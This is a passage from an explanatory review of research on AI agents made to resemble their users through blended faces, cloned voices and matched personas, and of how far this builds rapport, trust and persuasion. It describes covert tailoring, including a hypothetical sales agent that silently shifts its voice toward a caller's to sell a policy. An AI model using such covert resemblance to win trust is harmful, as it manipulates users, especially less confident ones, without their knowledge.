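# AI systems designed to resemble their users: effects on rapport, the line to manipulation, and regulation

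## What does it mean for an AI to resemble its user, and why might that build rapport?

Designers can make an AI system resemble its user by blending the user's face into an avatar's, moving a synthetic voice toward the user's own, copying the user's nods and turns of phrase, or giving a chatbot the user's temperament, politics, accent or life story. The idea comes from social psychology, where decades of experiments have found that people tend to like strangers who resemble them. Researchers have since tried it on robots, animated characters and chatbots. Chatbots can easily take on a new character for every conversation.

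In a hypothetical case, a woman phones an insurer and an AI sales agent answers. The software uses her first few sentences to compute a voiceprint, a list of numbers from a neural network that represents how a speaker's voice sounds. It does the same for the agent's synthetic voice and compares the two by cosine similarity, a score from -1 to 1 for how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Over the next minute, the software adjusts the agent's pitch, pace and timbre until the score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The caller doesn't notice the change, though she may find the agent easy to talk to, and she buys the policy.

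The caller may have liked the agent more because of the shift. She may also have trusted it more, expecting its statements to be true and its advice to be sound. And she did what it suggested. Liking, trust and compliance don't always change together. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes an earlier restaurant-ranking experiment in which dominant people rated a dominant system more highly and submissive people preferred a submissive one, but the match had no effect on persuasiveness. A study that measures only liking therefore can't show whether the caller would have bought the policy without the shift.

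### Rapport, and the kinds of resemblance

Rapport is a felt connection between conversation partners. The psychologists Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal described it in 1990 as "mutual attention, positivity, and coordination", and Oh, Jung and colleagues applied that definition to chatbots in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026). They measured rapport by asking people after a chat to rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I feel a bond between this virtual agent and myself". This questionnaire measures only the user's side of the rapport, although the definition treats rapport as mutual. That is enough for most purposes here, because the user's side is what designers hope to change.

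User-matched design means giving an AI system features because the particular user has them. For example, an operator matches a caller from Glasgow if its phone system sends her to an agent with a Scottish accent because of her own accent. If she reaches that agent by chance, the operator hasn't matched her. An agent that is warm or cute to everybody isn't user-matched either, however well it works.

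An AI can resemble its user in face, voice, movement, personality, opinions and social identity. Matching a face or movements requires an embodied agent, which has a face or body, either as a physical robot or as an avatar on a screen or in virtual reality. Researchers who study faces often use a self-morph, an image that blends the viewer's face with a stranger's. Mimicry is copying a partner's movements or speech patterns after a short delay during the interaction. An AI can match personality, opinions and identity through text alone, as part of its persona, the character it presents through its name, background, manner and views.

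Discussions of "similarity" tend not to distinguish real resemblances from fictional ones. If a synthetic voice sounds like the caller's, the resemblance is real, and anyone with the right software can check it. But when a chatbot says it lost its job in the same round of layoffs as the user, that shared experience is fiction, which the user may or may not recognize.

It also matters who chose the match. A user may pick a voice with her own accent, or the operator (the company that runs the system) may pick it for her. In other cases, the system creates several matches and the user chooses among them. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, a chatbot asked people about a worry over work or career, then composed five characters who had been through something similar, and each person picked one.

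Whether a user knows that a system was designed to resemble her is separate from whether she chose the resemblance. An operator can match a caller's voice without asking, but tell her so at the start of the call. A user who freely chooses a voice because it "sounds nice" may never notice that it sounds like her. Covert tailoring is user-matched design that the user neither asked for nor was told about, and most of the worry about manipulation is about this kind of design.

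### Byrne's strangers

The American psychologist Donn Byrne developed the standard experiment on resemblance and liking in the 1960s. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, and later read a stranger's answers to the same questions and rated the stranger. The stranger was usually fictitious, and the experimenter had filled in the answers to agree with the participant's on a chosen share of the items. The stranger was in effect a paper version of a user-matched agent, because the experimenter set the degree of resemblance without the participant's knowledge.

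Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, varied how participants met the stranger. Some watched a colour film with sound, some heard a tape, and some read a duplicated attitude questionnaire. All of them learned 12 of the stranger's opinions. Liking rose with the share of agreement, without significant differences between film, tape and paper, and a straight line fitted the data:

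Y = 6.74X + 5.06

Here X is the proportion of opinions in common, from 0 to 1, and Y is liking, the sum of two seven-point ratings, from 2 to 14. A stranger who disagreed about everything would score 5.06, and one who agreed about everything would score 11.80. Each additional shared opinion, out of 12, adds about 0.56 points. If this linear relationship holds for machines, an operator gains from any increase in agreement, without having to reach a threshold first. The agent doesn't need a face either, since a page of answers had about the same effect as a person on film.

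The effect extended beyond liking. Using the same kind of questionnaire, Griffitt found that the share of agreement also predicted how pleasant people expected contact with the stranger to be, and how quickly they thought they would solve a problem with the stranger. The second expectation is closer to trust because it concerns performance, and participants had almost nothing to base it on.

This is also the procedure's weakness, because participants had almost nothing except the opinions by which to judge the stranger. Finding out how much agreement matters when people know more about the stranger requires comparing many studies on a common scale.

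### Reading the numbers

Two measures of effect size recur in this research. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate a matched agent 4.7 on average and an unmatched one 4.5, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Then the effect size, d, is 0.2, which statisticians conventionally call small (0.5 is medium, 0.8 large). If we drew one person at random from each group, the person with the matched agent would give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if matching made no difference.

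A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from -1 to 1. If similarity and liking correlate at r = 0.5, people one standard deviation above average in similarity will on average be half a standard deviation above average in liking. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, here a quarter. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²) converts r to d.

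Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. They distinguished actual similarity, measured from outside, from perceived similarity, which is how similar a person feels to someone else. Attraction correlated with actual similarity at r = 0.47 (d ≈ 1.06) and with perceived similarity at r = 0.39 (d ≈ 0.85), both large effects by the usual standards of psychology.

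These averages combine studies from three settings, though, and the effect of actual similarity differed among them. Actual similarity predicted attraction in studies where people never met and, significantly less strongly, in those where they interacted briefly. In existing relationships, its effect was no longer significant. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings. According to PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, a later review of long-term couples also found only a modest and inconsistent link between actual similarity and how relationships turn out.

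Perceived similarity could be a result of rapport as much as a source of it, so the evidence does not quite justify designing for the feeling of resemblance and ignoring actual resemblance. In Byrne's experiments the researcher set the degree of agreement, so the agreement must have caused the liking. In an existing relationship nobody sets the degree of agreement, and people may well come to see themselves as similar to a partner because they like the partner.

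The decline suggests that an AI system's resemblance to its user should have the most effect in first encounters, such as a sales call, a customer-service chat, or meeting a robot in a hotel lobby. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year has many other things to judge it by. Single-session experiments cannot show whether the decline carries over from people to machines.

### Why resemblance might work on a machine

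Psychologists have offered several explanations of the similarity-attraction effect, the tendency to like people more when they resemble oneself. These explanations lead to different predictions when the partner is a machine.

One explanation is that most people think fairly well of themselves, and some of that feeling may transfer to whatever reminds them of themselves. People with a low opinion of themselves should therefore respond less. Byrne's own account, the reinforcement model, is similar. It holds that agreement is rewarding because it confirms one's view of the world, and that the pleasure attaches to whoever supplied it. Neither account requires the partner to have a mind or the user to notice the likeness, so a machine should benefit about as much as a person does. Resemblance should mainly produce liking, since a warm feeling is no reason to think an agent's mortgage advice is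 sound, though it may still lead users to think so.

The information-processing account holds that users infer an agent's good qualities from its similarity to them. People presumably think their own opinions are correct, so a stranger who shares one seems to have good judgement, and probably other good qualities too. The account predicts that similarity will increase trust as well as liking, but only when the shared feature is informative. An opinion about taxation, for example, reveals more about a person than the shape of their nose does. The account also predicts that the effect is fragile. Once a user learns that the operator set the agent's opinions to match hers, she can no longer infer anything about the agent from their agreement, and her goodwill should fade.

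These two accounts are hard to separate even among humans. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) compared them across 240 laboratory studies, looking at factors such as how central the attitudes were to the person and how salient the information was. Shared attitudes do seem to increase attraction more when they are strongly held, with pooled effects of r = 0.44 for strongly held attitudes and r = 0.22 for weakly held ones in *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* (2020). But either account can explain this difference, because a firm conviction may reveal more about a person and is also more pleasant to have confirmed.

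Kinship is a narrower explanation. Facial resemblance is a clue to common ancestry, and humans may have evolved to show people who look like them some of the goodwill they show relatives. If so, an AI could build rapport this way only by sharing features that run in families, chiefly the face and perhaps the voice, and its face would have to look human. Sharing the user's politics would not trigger this response. Users know that an avatar is not a relative, so the response would have to occur despite that knowledge. In a romantic companion app, a family resemblance should, if anything, put users off.

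Finally, resemblance may signal membership of a group. An accent, a first name or a home town can mark someone as "one of us", and people tend to favour their own group. Shared membership matters more here than the degree of likeness, so a label alone might be enough, and the effect should be strongest when the group matters to the user at that moment. A review of research on AI advisers is consistent with this account. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) found that perceived similarity makes people more likely to use advice from both humans and AI, but that demographic similarity matters for an AI only when designers have made it humanlike. Without humanlike features, an AI gives users no basis for seeing it as a group member. But a humanlike AI that claims to belong to a group can strike the group's real members as an impostor.

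Different ones of these explanations could be right for different features. An experiment with self-morphs provides evidence about kinship and self-regard, but not about what people infer from shared opinions.

### Do people treat machines as social partners?

A machine has no relatives, no home town and, on most views, no convictions, so these predictions need a reason why people would respond to it as if it did. The usual reason comes from work in the 1990s known as "computers are social actors", in which Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and others argued that people apply social habits to machines even though they know the machine is not a person. Oh and colleagues cite findings that people disclosed more about themselves after a computer had "disclosed" something first, and that they judged computers and robots more favourably when the experimenter presented the machines as members of the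 participants' own group. Nass and Lee found early evidence that users prefer a computer personality like their own.

Recent evidence on similarity only partly supports the claim. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that took a set position and behaved as an extrovert or an introvert. Participants found a model that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, as research on humans would predict. Shared personality had little effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and less competent. People seem to apply some social habits to machines, but any particular habit may not carry over. Habits may also have changed since the 1990s, when participants had hardly ever conversed with a computer. Many people now do so daily and have firm ideas about what a good assistant is like.

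### What people can customise in late 2026

Consumer assistants now come with faces, voices and characters, which users can largely customize. Meta added real-time voice and an animated avatar to its agent, Muse, in November 2026, at first only in the United States. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, reports that there are hundreds of voices. The company's press release, carried by WebWire as *Give Your Muse a Voice*, suggests "the energy of a New Yorker or the flair of a pirate". Users can change the voice at any time and keep the avatar off the screen, beside the conversation or at full size. The pirate voice presumably matches very few users, but a New Yorker who chooses the New Yorker voice has knowingly made herself a user-matched agent.

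OpenAI's equivalent, the Dot, is a personal agent inside ChatGPT in the form of a plush-looking creature. Each user gets one, and Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, describes customising its appearance and naming it Puck. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, reports that ChatGPT itself has five settings for how it talks and that most people have never opened them. If that is right, the operator's defaults determine how ChatGPT talks to most users.

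Those defaults are meant to build trust through cuteness rather than resemblance. *Cute AI mascots* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24, describes cuteness as a deliberate strategy in both Muse and Dots, and cites a 2024 study in which a baby-like appearance made users more attached to AI agents and more inclined to trust them. Cuteness requires no data about the individual user. Apple has taken the opposite approach with its new Siri, which its chief executive, John Ternus, said was "not designed to be your friend".

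An AI can also come to resemble its user by adapting over time, which falls between the user choosing the resemblance and the operator matching the AI to the user. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. On its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a Dot will learn the user's preferences and way of thinking, and a heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls Dots "an extension of you". Most of this is ordinary service, since an assistant can learn how someone likes her slides laid out without becoming like her. But if it also starts to reason as she does and repeat her own views back to her, it has moved toward user-matched design, even though nobody chose the match.

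Product announcements are a poor guide to whether operators make their agents resemble users, because a company that quietly shifted its agent's voice toward each caller's would have little reason to mention it. Outsiders could check by having people with very different voices call the same agent and comparing the voiceprints of its replies.

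## Do people trust an agent more when its face is partly their own?

A self-morph can contain a set proportion of the viewer's face without the viewer noticing. Early experiments suggested that people trust such faces more. Larger experiments have since found little or no effect, and it isn't clear which results a designer should believe.

### Making a self-morph

A self-morph starts from two frontal photographs, one of the viewer and one of a stranger, usually of the same sex. The researcher marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software then moves each point to a position between the two originals, stretches both photographs to fit, and mixes their colours pixel by pixel. In a 40:60 blend, the viewer contributes 40% of every position and colour:

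blend = 0.4 × viewer + 0.6 × stranger

If the viewer's mouth is 60 pixels wide and the stranger's is 50, the new face has a mouth 54 pixels wide.

For *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) photographed students about a week before the experiment, under constant lighting, with neutral expressions and without glasses, piercings or make-up. They digitally removed scars and birthmarks, cut out each student's eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, fitted these into the outline of a stranger's face, and blended the two at 40:60. All the students and strangers were white, so apparent race did not vary with resemblance.

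The blended face gives people little to recognise themselves by. It has the stranger's outline and no distinguishing marks, and most of the rest also comes from the stranger. The students also had no reason to look for their own faces, because the researchers had told them that the photographs were for other players to see. Two of the 66 still recognised themselves, which suggests that 40% is close to the largest share of a person's own face that can go unnoticed.

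The comparison picture must also be a blend. Averaged faces tend to look more attractive, so people might trust a self-morph more than an ordinary photograph even if resemblance had no effect. Researchers therefore blend a stranger's face with another participant's, and one person's self-morph can serve as another person's control.

### From trust games to elections

The psychologist Lisa DeBruine started this line of work with an experiment, *Facial resemblance enhances trust* (2002). Participants played a two-person game for money and saw a face for each supposed partner. The first player could take an even split of a small sum, or let the partner divide a larger one and risk the partner keeping most of it. Players took that risk more often when the partner's face contained some of their own. Other people who didn't resemble the faces saw the same pictures and showed no such preference,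 so the faces weren't simply more trustworthy-looking.

The experiment measured trust through a decision with money at stake, which makes the result more impressive than a questionnaire rating. But when players divided the larger sum themselves, they cheated lookalikes as often as anyone else. This fits poorly with the kinship explanation, since goodwill towards relatives should include treating them fairly. The experiment was also small, with 24 participants and eight photographs by Giang and colleagues' count.

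Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested face blending on national samples of American voters in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008). A week before the 2004 presidential election, they showed voters pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry. For some voters, they blended the voter's own face into one candidate's picture, at roughly 40% voter to 60% candidate. Weak partisans and independents shifted towards the candidate blended with their own face, but strong partisans did not. In an experiment during Florida's 2006 race for governor, voters preferred whichever of two less familiar candidates, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, resembled them.

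The third experiment compared the effects of facial resemblance, party and policy, using possible 2008 candidates from Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani to much less familiar names. Party and policy mattered far more than resemblance, which helped mainly the unfamiliar candidates. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?* took this as evidence that a candidate's appearance has little influence. The findings also fit the pattern among human strangers, where resemblance matters less once people have other information. A newly launched agent is more like an obscure candidate for governor than a sitting president, so the Florida result is more relevant to AI.

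Giang and colleagues are more skeptical of this evidence. Across these experiments and an earlier set by the same group, they found only one in which resemblance had an overall effect on political preference. The others showed effects that depended on another factor, and these did not replicate reliably. A researcher who looks separately at partisans, independents, men and women has several chances to find a difference by chance alone. It is plausible that people without a firm preference are easier to sway, but that plausibility can also make a chance finding about them convincing.

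One experiment looked at persuasion by a self-interested source, such as a sales agent. National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?* describes how Adam Richards and Dale Hample photographed 94 students, then weeks later emailed each of them a speech about campus parking with a picture of the supposed speaker. When the picture showed a stranger's face, readers responded worse to a speech that stressed the speaker's own interests than to an unselfish one. When the face was blended with the reader's own, the selfish speech did no worse than the unselfish one.

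If that holds up, resemblance might not make an agent more persuasive in general but could stop people from discounting its advice when it has something to sell. However, the study had only 94 people in four groups, so the difference between any two groups has to reach about d = 0.6 to be statistically significant. Although Richards and Hample did find a significant interaction between resemblance and self-interest, their failure to find a penalty for the selfish lookalike is weak evidence that readers didn't penalize it.

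### When the lookalike is unhelpful

Unlike a face in a photograph, an agent can let its user down. In *Effects of facial similarity on user responses to embodied agents*, Van Vugt, Bailenson and colleagues (2010) had 64 undergraduates interact with two agents, one designed to look somewhat like the student and one not. The agents helped some students with the task and hindered others. The students did not consciously detect the resemblance.

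Students felt more involved with a helpful agent when it looked like them, and involvement is close to what rapport means here. When the agent was unhelpful, men reacted more negatively to it if it looked like them, but women did not. The researchers also measured how distant students felt from the agent and whether they intended to use it, but the gain they report for the helpful lookalike is in involvement.

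The men's reaction resembles the black-sheep effect, in which people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. It may also be a fluke. If the sample split evenly by sex and by condition, only about 16 men met the unhelpful agents, and neither the kinship nor the self-regard explanation predicts a difference between men and women. The risk still matters in practice, because every real assistant sometimes fails, and an operator who designs one to look like its user can't choose which conversations go badly.

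### Three studies that found no effect

Peer, Samat and Acquisti (2018), in *Can Digital Face Morphs Influence Attitudes and Online Behaviors?*, wanted to know whether an advertiser could use self-morphs covertly. They asked about 10,000 online workers for a link to their Facebook profile. About 41% gave one, and 20% had usable public pictures. The researchers blended these pictures with stock photographs and used the blended faces in two experiments.

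In the first experiment, 188 men imagined hiring a private music teacher and chose between two with similar experience and rates. One teacher's face was blended with the participant's own, and the other's with another participant's. The men chose the teacher who shared their features 49% of the time. With this sample size, the true share could be between about 42% and 56%, so the experiment would have missed a slight preference.

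In the second, 310 women saw a therapist who was either a self-morph or a control, and answered sensitive questions. Those who saw the self-morph admitted to slightly less on average (2.91 against 3.08), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.35, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance alone about a third of the time).

Having found nothing twice, Peer and colleagues ran a larger study of 495 men and women in the laboratory, with high-quality photographs. This time participants only rated faces. Average trustworthiness was 4.59 for self-morphs and 4.46 for controls, and the difference produced a test statistic, t, of 1.202. For two groups of about equal size, t converts to an effect size and a margin of error:

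d = 2t / √N = 2 × 1.202 / √495 ≈ 0.108

standard error ≈ 2 / √N ≈ 0.090

95% interval = 0.108 ± 1.96 × 0.090, or about −0.07 to 0.28

The interval rules out a medium or large effect, but not a small one. It runs from a slightly lower rating for a self-morph to a rating about a third of a point higher. Although this study was far larger than DeBruine's, it can't establish on its own that there is no effect.

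Participants in the third study liked self-morphs slightly more than controls (4.17 against 3.96, d = 0.18), a borderline result (p = 0.05). But they rated six qualities, from attractiveness to knowledge, and six independent tests would produce at least one result at that level about 26% of the time even if resemblance had no effect. In both earlier studies, participants liked the self-morph slightly less than the control. Averaging the second and third studies, weighted by sample size, gives d ≈ 0.05 for liking and about the same for trust, with intervals from about −0.09 to 0.19. If the two samples are comparable, even a conventionally small effect looks unlikely.

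Giang and colleagues had found a similar result with a different method. After exclusions, 58 students played an investment game with 40 partners, half of whom had faces blended with the student's own. Students chose whether to risk 15 or 30 cents on each partner, and half of the partners cheated. Students risked no more on lookalikes and rated them no more likable. When they recognised a face but had forgotten how that partner behaved, they were no more likely to guess that a lookalike had cooperated.

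This result is hard to dismiss because the method works for other features of a face. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people invested more with partners whose faces other people found likable. The students also recognised the self-morphs better afterwards (0.44 against 0.37 on a scale where 0 is guessing), so they apparently registered something familiar in the lookalikes without treating it as a reason for trust. An advertiser may benefit from being remembered, even without rapport.

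### Why the results conflict

Image quality can explain at most part of the conflict, even though people's Facebook pictures vary in angle, lighting and expression. Peer and colleagues' third study used laboratory photographs and found a more favourable effect on trust than their second (0.11 against −0.03), but a gap of that size easily arises by chance between samples like these. Poor blending would also spoil the control faces as much as the self-morphs.

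It could still hide a real effect. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that an avatar's visual realism influences how much people trust it, and that moderately realistic avatars often strike people as uncanny. Someone who finds a face strange may not respond to its subtler features. Image generators can now blend faces without the ghostly edges that older software left, so this is easier to test than it was in 2018.

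The blends may have contained too little of the viewer. That seems unlikely in Giang and colleagues' study, where sixteen outside raters judged the students to be more closely related to their self-morphs than real parents were to their own children. But Peer and colleagues' participants felt hardly any resemblance, rating self-morphs 3.51 for similarity to themselves, compared with 3.41 for controls. If perceived similarity builds rapport, a self-morph subtle enough to escape notice may also be too subtle to create any sense of likeness.

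Such ratings are hard to interpret, though, because trusting someone can also make them seem more similar to oneself. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) studied this reverse effect, in which people see a partner's face as more like their own after the partner has behaved in a trustworthy way.

Adding more of the viewer's face to an agent's might not raise trust. *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females* varied the strength of resemblance by morphing an average face of the opposite sex in steps towards either the participant's face or someone else's. Participants trusted all degrees of self-resemblance about equally, but they trusted the other faces less as those faces became more distinctive. This suggests that resemblance reduces the distrust people feel towards a distinctive face but doesn't otherwise add trust. If so, an agent with an average-looking face would gain little from resembling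 its user.

Small samples explain more. In an experiment with 24 people who each see both kinds of face, the average difference has to exceed about 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.1, a study of that size will usually find no significant effect and may never be published. A study that does find one will have overestimated it about fourfold or more. This is a good reason to doubt that the effect is as large as DeBruine reported, though it doesn't show that the result was a fluke.

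The choice of task also matters, and it may reconcile the early findings with the later ones. Giang and colleagues report that most of DeBruine's later studies started with a composite of 20 faces. She blended the participant's face into one version and other people's faces into others, showed the versions together, and asked the participant to pick the most trustworthy. The versions were otherwise identical, so participants could judge only by resemblance. Giang and colleagues consider the task highly artificial and designed to detect minimal effects.

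Peer and colleagues also had participants choose between two faces, presented as music teachers, but these faces included the features of different strangers from stock photographs. If one stranger had kinder eyes, that could easily outweigh a slight preference for one's own features. Using an agent is closer to this situation, because users also respond to its voice, expression and answers.

The result can reverse depending on which question researchers ask. *Trustworthy not lustworthy*, from the University of Aberdeen, reports that most participants in one of DeBruine's forced-choice studies picked the face resembling their own as more trustworthy, but preferred the other face when asked which was more attractive for a relationship. Averaging the two answers into a single "positive response" would have shown very little effect.

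The most likely explanation for these results is that self-resemblance has a real but tiny effect, which researchers can detect when they hold everything else constant but not when faces differ in the usual ways. A study would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Few psychology laboratories recruit that many, but a company with millions of users could run the test quickly and might find even a tiny effect worthwhile.

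### Avatars that users can recognise

With generated avatars, much of the recent work uses faces that people are meant to recognise as their own. *Future You* (2025), for example, created AI-generated digital twins of users to strengthen their sense of connection with their future selves. *CyberSelf* (2026) put users in virtual reality with an avatar that had their face and voice and offered emotional support, and reported that this could help them regulate their emotions.

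*CyberSelf* proposes that this benefit arises because users can see the avatar both as themselves and as someone else, which lets them look at their troubles from an observer's position. This explanation has little to do with trusting a partner. The paper also suggests that a familiar face and voice together strengthen trust, but only as a possible mechanism. Finding comfort in talking to an avatar of oneself does not by itself make a person more willing to take investment advice from a machine.

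Recognisable doubles can also repel people. Weisman and Peña (2021), in *Face the Uncanny*, studied talking heads made to look like the participant and traced their effect on emotional trust in AI to how uncanny the heads seemed. The uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a face that is almost but not quite human, is presumably worse when the face is their own.

A moderate likeness may work best. *Do You Get Déjà Vu* (2023) compared avatars in social virtual reality that were identical to the participant, moderately similar, or dissimilar, and found the moderately similar ones most persuasive. The identical avatars were less persuasive, even though participants rated both kinds of lookalike as less eerie and easier to communicate with than the dissimilar avatars.

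A fuller study from the same year, *A feeling of déjà vu* (2023), also concluded that moderate similarity could make avatars more persuasive, and found a stronger effect in people with relatively low self-esteem. This counts against the idea that people like what resembles them because they think well of themselves, which would predict a weaker effect in this group. People who doubt themselves may be easier to persuade, or may find it reassuring to meet somebody like them. Either way, if the finding replicates, the technique would work best on some of the people least able to resist it.

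Both studies concern social virtual reality, where people usually assume that another person is behind the avatar. An agent that users know to be a machine may not get the same benefit. These results also do not overturn the null findings on self-morphs, because a user has far more resemblance to notice in an avatar that shares her general appearance than in a photograph with a trace of her features.

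### Familiar faces

An agent's face that is blended with the viewer's own both resembles the viewer and looks familiar, so the blend alone can't show which of the two matters. *Startling similarity*, which describes the evidence on self-resemblance as mixed, notes that people tend to prefer what they have seen often. If familiarity explains the early results, blending in the face of the viewer's sister or a well-known newsreader would work as well as blending in the viewer's own.

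Two experiments with famous faces had different results. In DeBruine's 2002 paper, making partners resemble a celebrity instead of the player had no effect on trust. Robin Tanner and Ahreum Maeng later blended celebrities' faces into unfamiliar ones, choosing celebrities because they are familiar to participants without resembling them. *A Tiger and a President* reported that this could influence trust even when people didn't recognise the celebrity. However, celebrities have reputations, so the effect may have come from people's opinions of them rather than from familiarity.

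Familiarity seems to have a stronger effect when users recognize it. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual-reality experiment by Fu-Chia Yang, Siqi Guo and Christos Mousas. Participants talked about game development with two AI agents. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a professor of the subject whom they knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both agents had the same knowledge, but participants rated the familiar one more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable.

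In this experiment, liking and trust rose together, and the agent also seemed more competent, though its actual competence hadn't changed. But the experiment compared an agent resembling a professor with one resembling no particular person. Participants may have trusted the agent because they knew the face, because they respected the professor, or because he teaches the subject under discussion. Testing an agent with the face of someone familiar who doesn't teach the subject, such as their bus driver, would help separate these explanations. The voice also changed with the face, so the increases can't be attributed to the face alone.

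Guo's remarks on design also help explain why covert self-morphs have so little effect. She says people recognise themselves by a few distinctive cues, such as thick black-framed glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle. Giang and colleagues removed or left out these cues so that participants would not notice the morph.

Patients also respond warmly to a familiar face. In *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, a pilot study of surgical patients, every participant found a highly realistic avatar of their own physician trustworthy, and on average they rated its eeriness 1.57 out of 5. They presumably trusted the physician already, and because all of them trusted the avatar, we can't tell from the results how much the likeness contributed.

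An agent with a professor's or surgeon's face isn't user-matched, because the face isn't the user's. People trust it because of the trust that particular person has earned, and whether the agent deserves that trust depends on whether the person stands behind what it says. The surgeon may have approved every answer, but a fraudster who copies the surgeon's face gains the same initial trust.

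## Does a voice like the user's own make an agent more persuasive?

People tend to like and trust a stranger's voice slightly more when it resembles their own. In one series of experiments, participants also took a financial risk more often when an AI agent spoke in a copy of their own voice. On a phone call, a caller's voice is easier to match than their face, because the call itself provides a recording to copy.

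### From speech to numbers and back

Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) describe how software makes a voiceprint in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*. The software first converts a few seconds of speech into a mel-spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, with the frequency scale stretched where human hearing is most sensitive. A neural network then turns the picture into a list of numbers (256 in this case).

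The researchers trained their network on about 1,000 hours of German speech from roughly 10,000 people. It learned to produce similar lists for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar lists for recordings of different speakers. The list therefore depends much more on the speaker's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, than on the words spoken. Individual numbers in the list need not correspond to named qualities such as pitch or hoarseness.

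The cosine similarity of two voiceprints, a and b, is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₅₆b₂₅₆) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of the list treated as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If voiceprints had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Different networks produce different lists, so a score of 0.6 from one system needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another.

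A voiceprint can also control a synthetic voice. The system in Schanke, Burtch and Ray's *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022) has three parts. An encoder computes the voiceprint from a short recording, a synthesiser uses it to turn text into a mel-spectrogram in that voice, and a vocoder converts the spectrogram into sound. The operator can give the agent a new voice by supplying a new voiceprint, without retraining anything. In *Your Robot, My Voice* (2025), Kuch, Heisler and colleagues needed only five sentences from each speaker to clone a voice, and the clones scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on average when compared with the original voices.

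An operator can make a partial copy of a user's voice by taking a weighted average of the user's voiceprint and a stranger's, as researchers do with pixels to make a self-morph. Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *VoiceMorph*, where each voiceprint was a list of 192 numbers. Later versions of Cartesia, the commercial service they used, don't allow this kind of mixing, so not every operator can adjust a voice this way. A resemblance can also be unintentional, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o occasionally imitated a user's voice during testing.

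### How much people prefer a similar voice

Jaggy and colleagues ran five online experiments with German participants and registered the plan for each in advance. All the voices were recordings of real people, not clones.

The first experiment tested whether cosine similarity reflects what people hear. In it, 94 listeners heard pairs of male strangers' voices, for up to five seconds each, and judged how alike they sounded. For a typical listener, these judgements correlated with the cosine scores at 0.37. People aren't very consistent at this task, which limits how well any software could predict their ratings. When 45 others rated the same 50 pairs twice, a typical person's two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.57.

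In the third experiment, 90 people compared strangers' voices with their own. The typical correlation fell to 0.11, and people rated the voices as less similar overall than listeners had when comparing two strangers' voices. Hearing a recording of themselves each time, rather than relying on memory, made no significant difference. This is surprising, since speakers hear themselves partly through the bones of the head and often find recordings of their own voice strange.

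In the last experiment, 93 listeners recorded their own voices and then each rated about 100 speakers of their own sex. For each listener, the researchers correlated the ranking of the voices by similarity to the listener with their ranking by likability, and did the same for trustworthiness. The median correlation was 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness. Among the middle half of listeners, both ranged from about 0.05 to 0.25. Squaring the medians gives

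0.15² ≈ 0.023 and 0.16² ≈ 0.026

For a typical listener, similarity accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in how they ranked the voices. The rest comes from other features of the voices, the words spoken, and inconsistency in the ratings.

The paper also reports that its statistical model explains 19% of the variation in each rating, but this is a poor measure of similarity's effect. The model gives each listener a personal baseline, so the 19% includes differences between people who rate nearly everyone as likable and people who rate hardly anyone so. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 98 people rated voices that were more or less typical of the speakers in the collection. The model explained 21% of the variation, even though typicality correlated with trustworthiness at a median of only 0.04.

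An even larger figure, 97% for likability, comes from sorting the voices into ten bands of similarity and averaging the ratings in each band. Averaging hundreds of ratings removes nearly all the variation among listeners and voices. The resulting smooth curve shows that the trend is consistent, but not that similarity matters much to any one listener.

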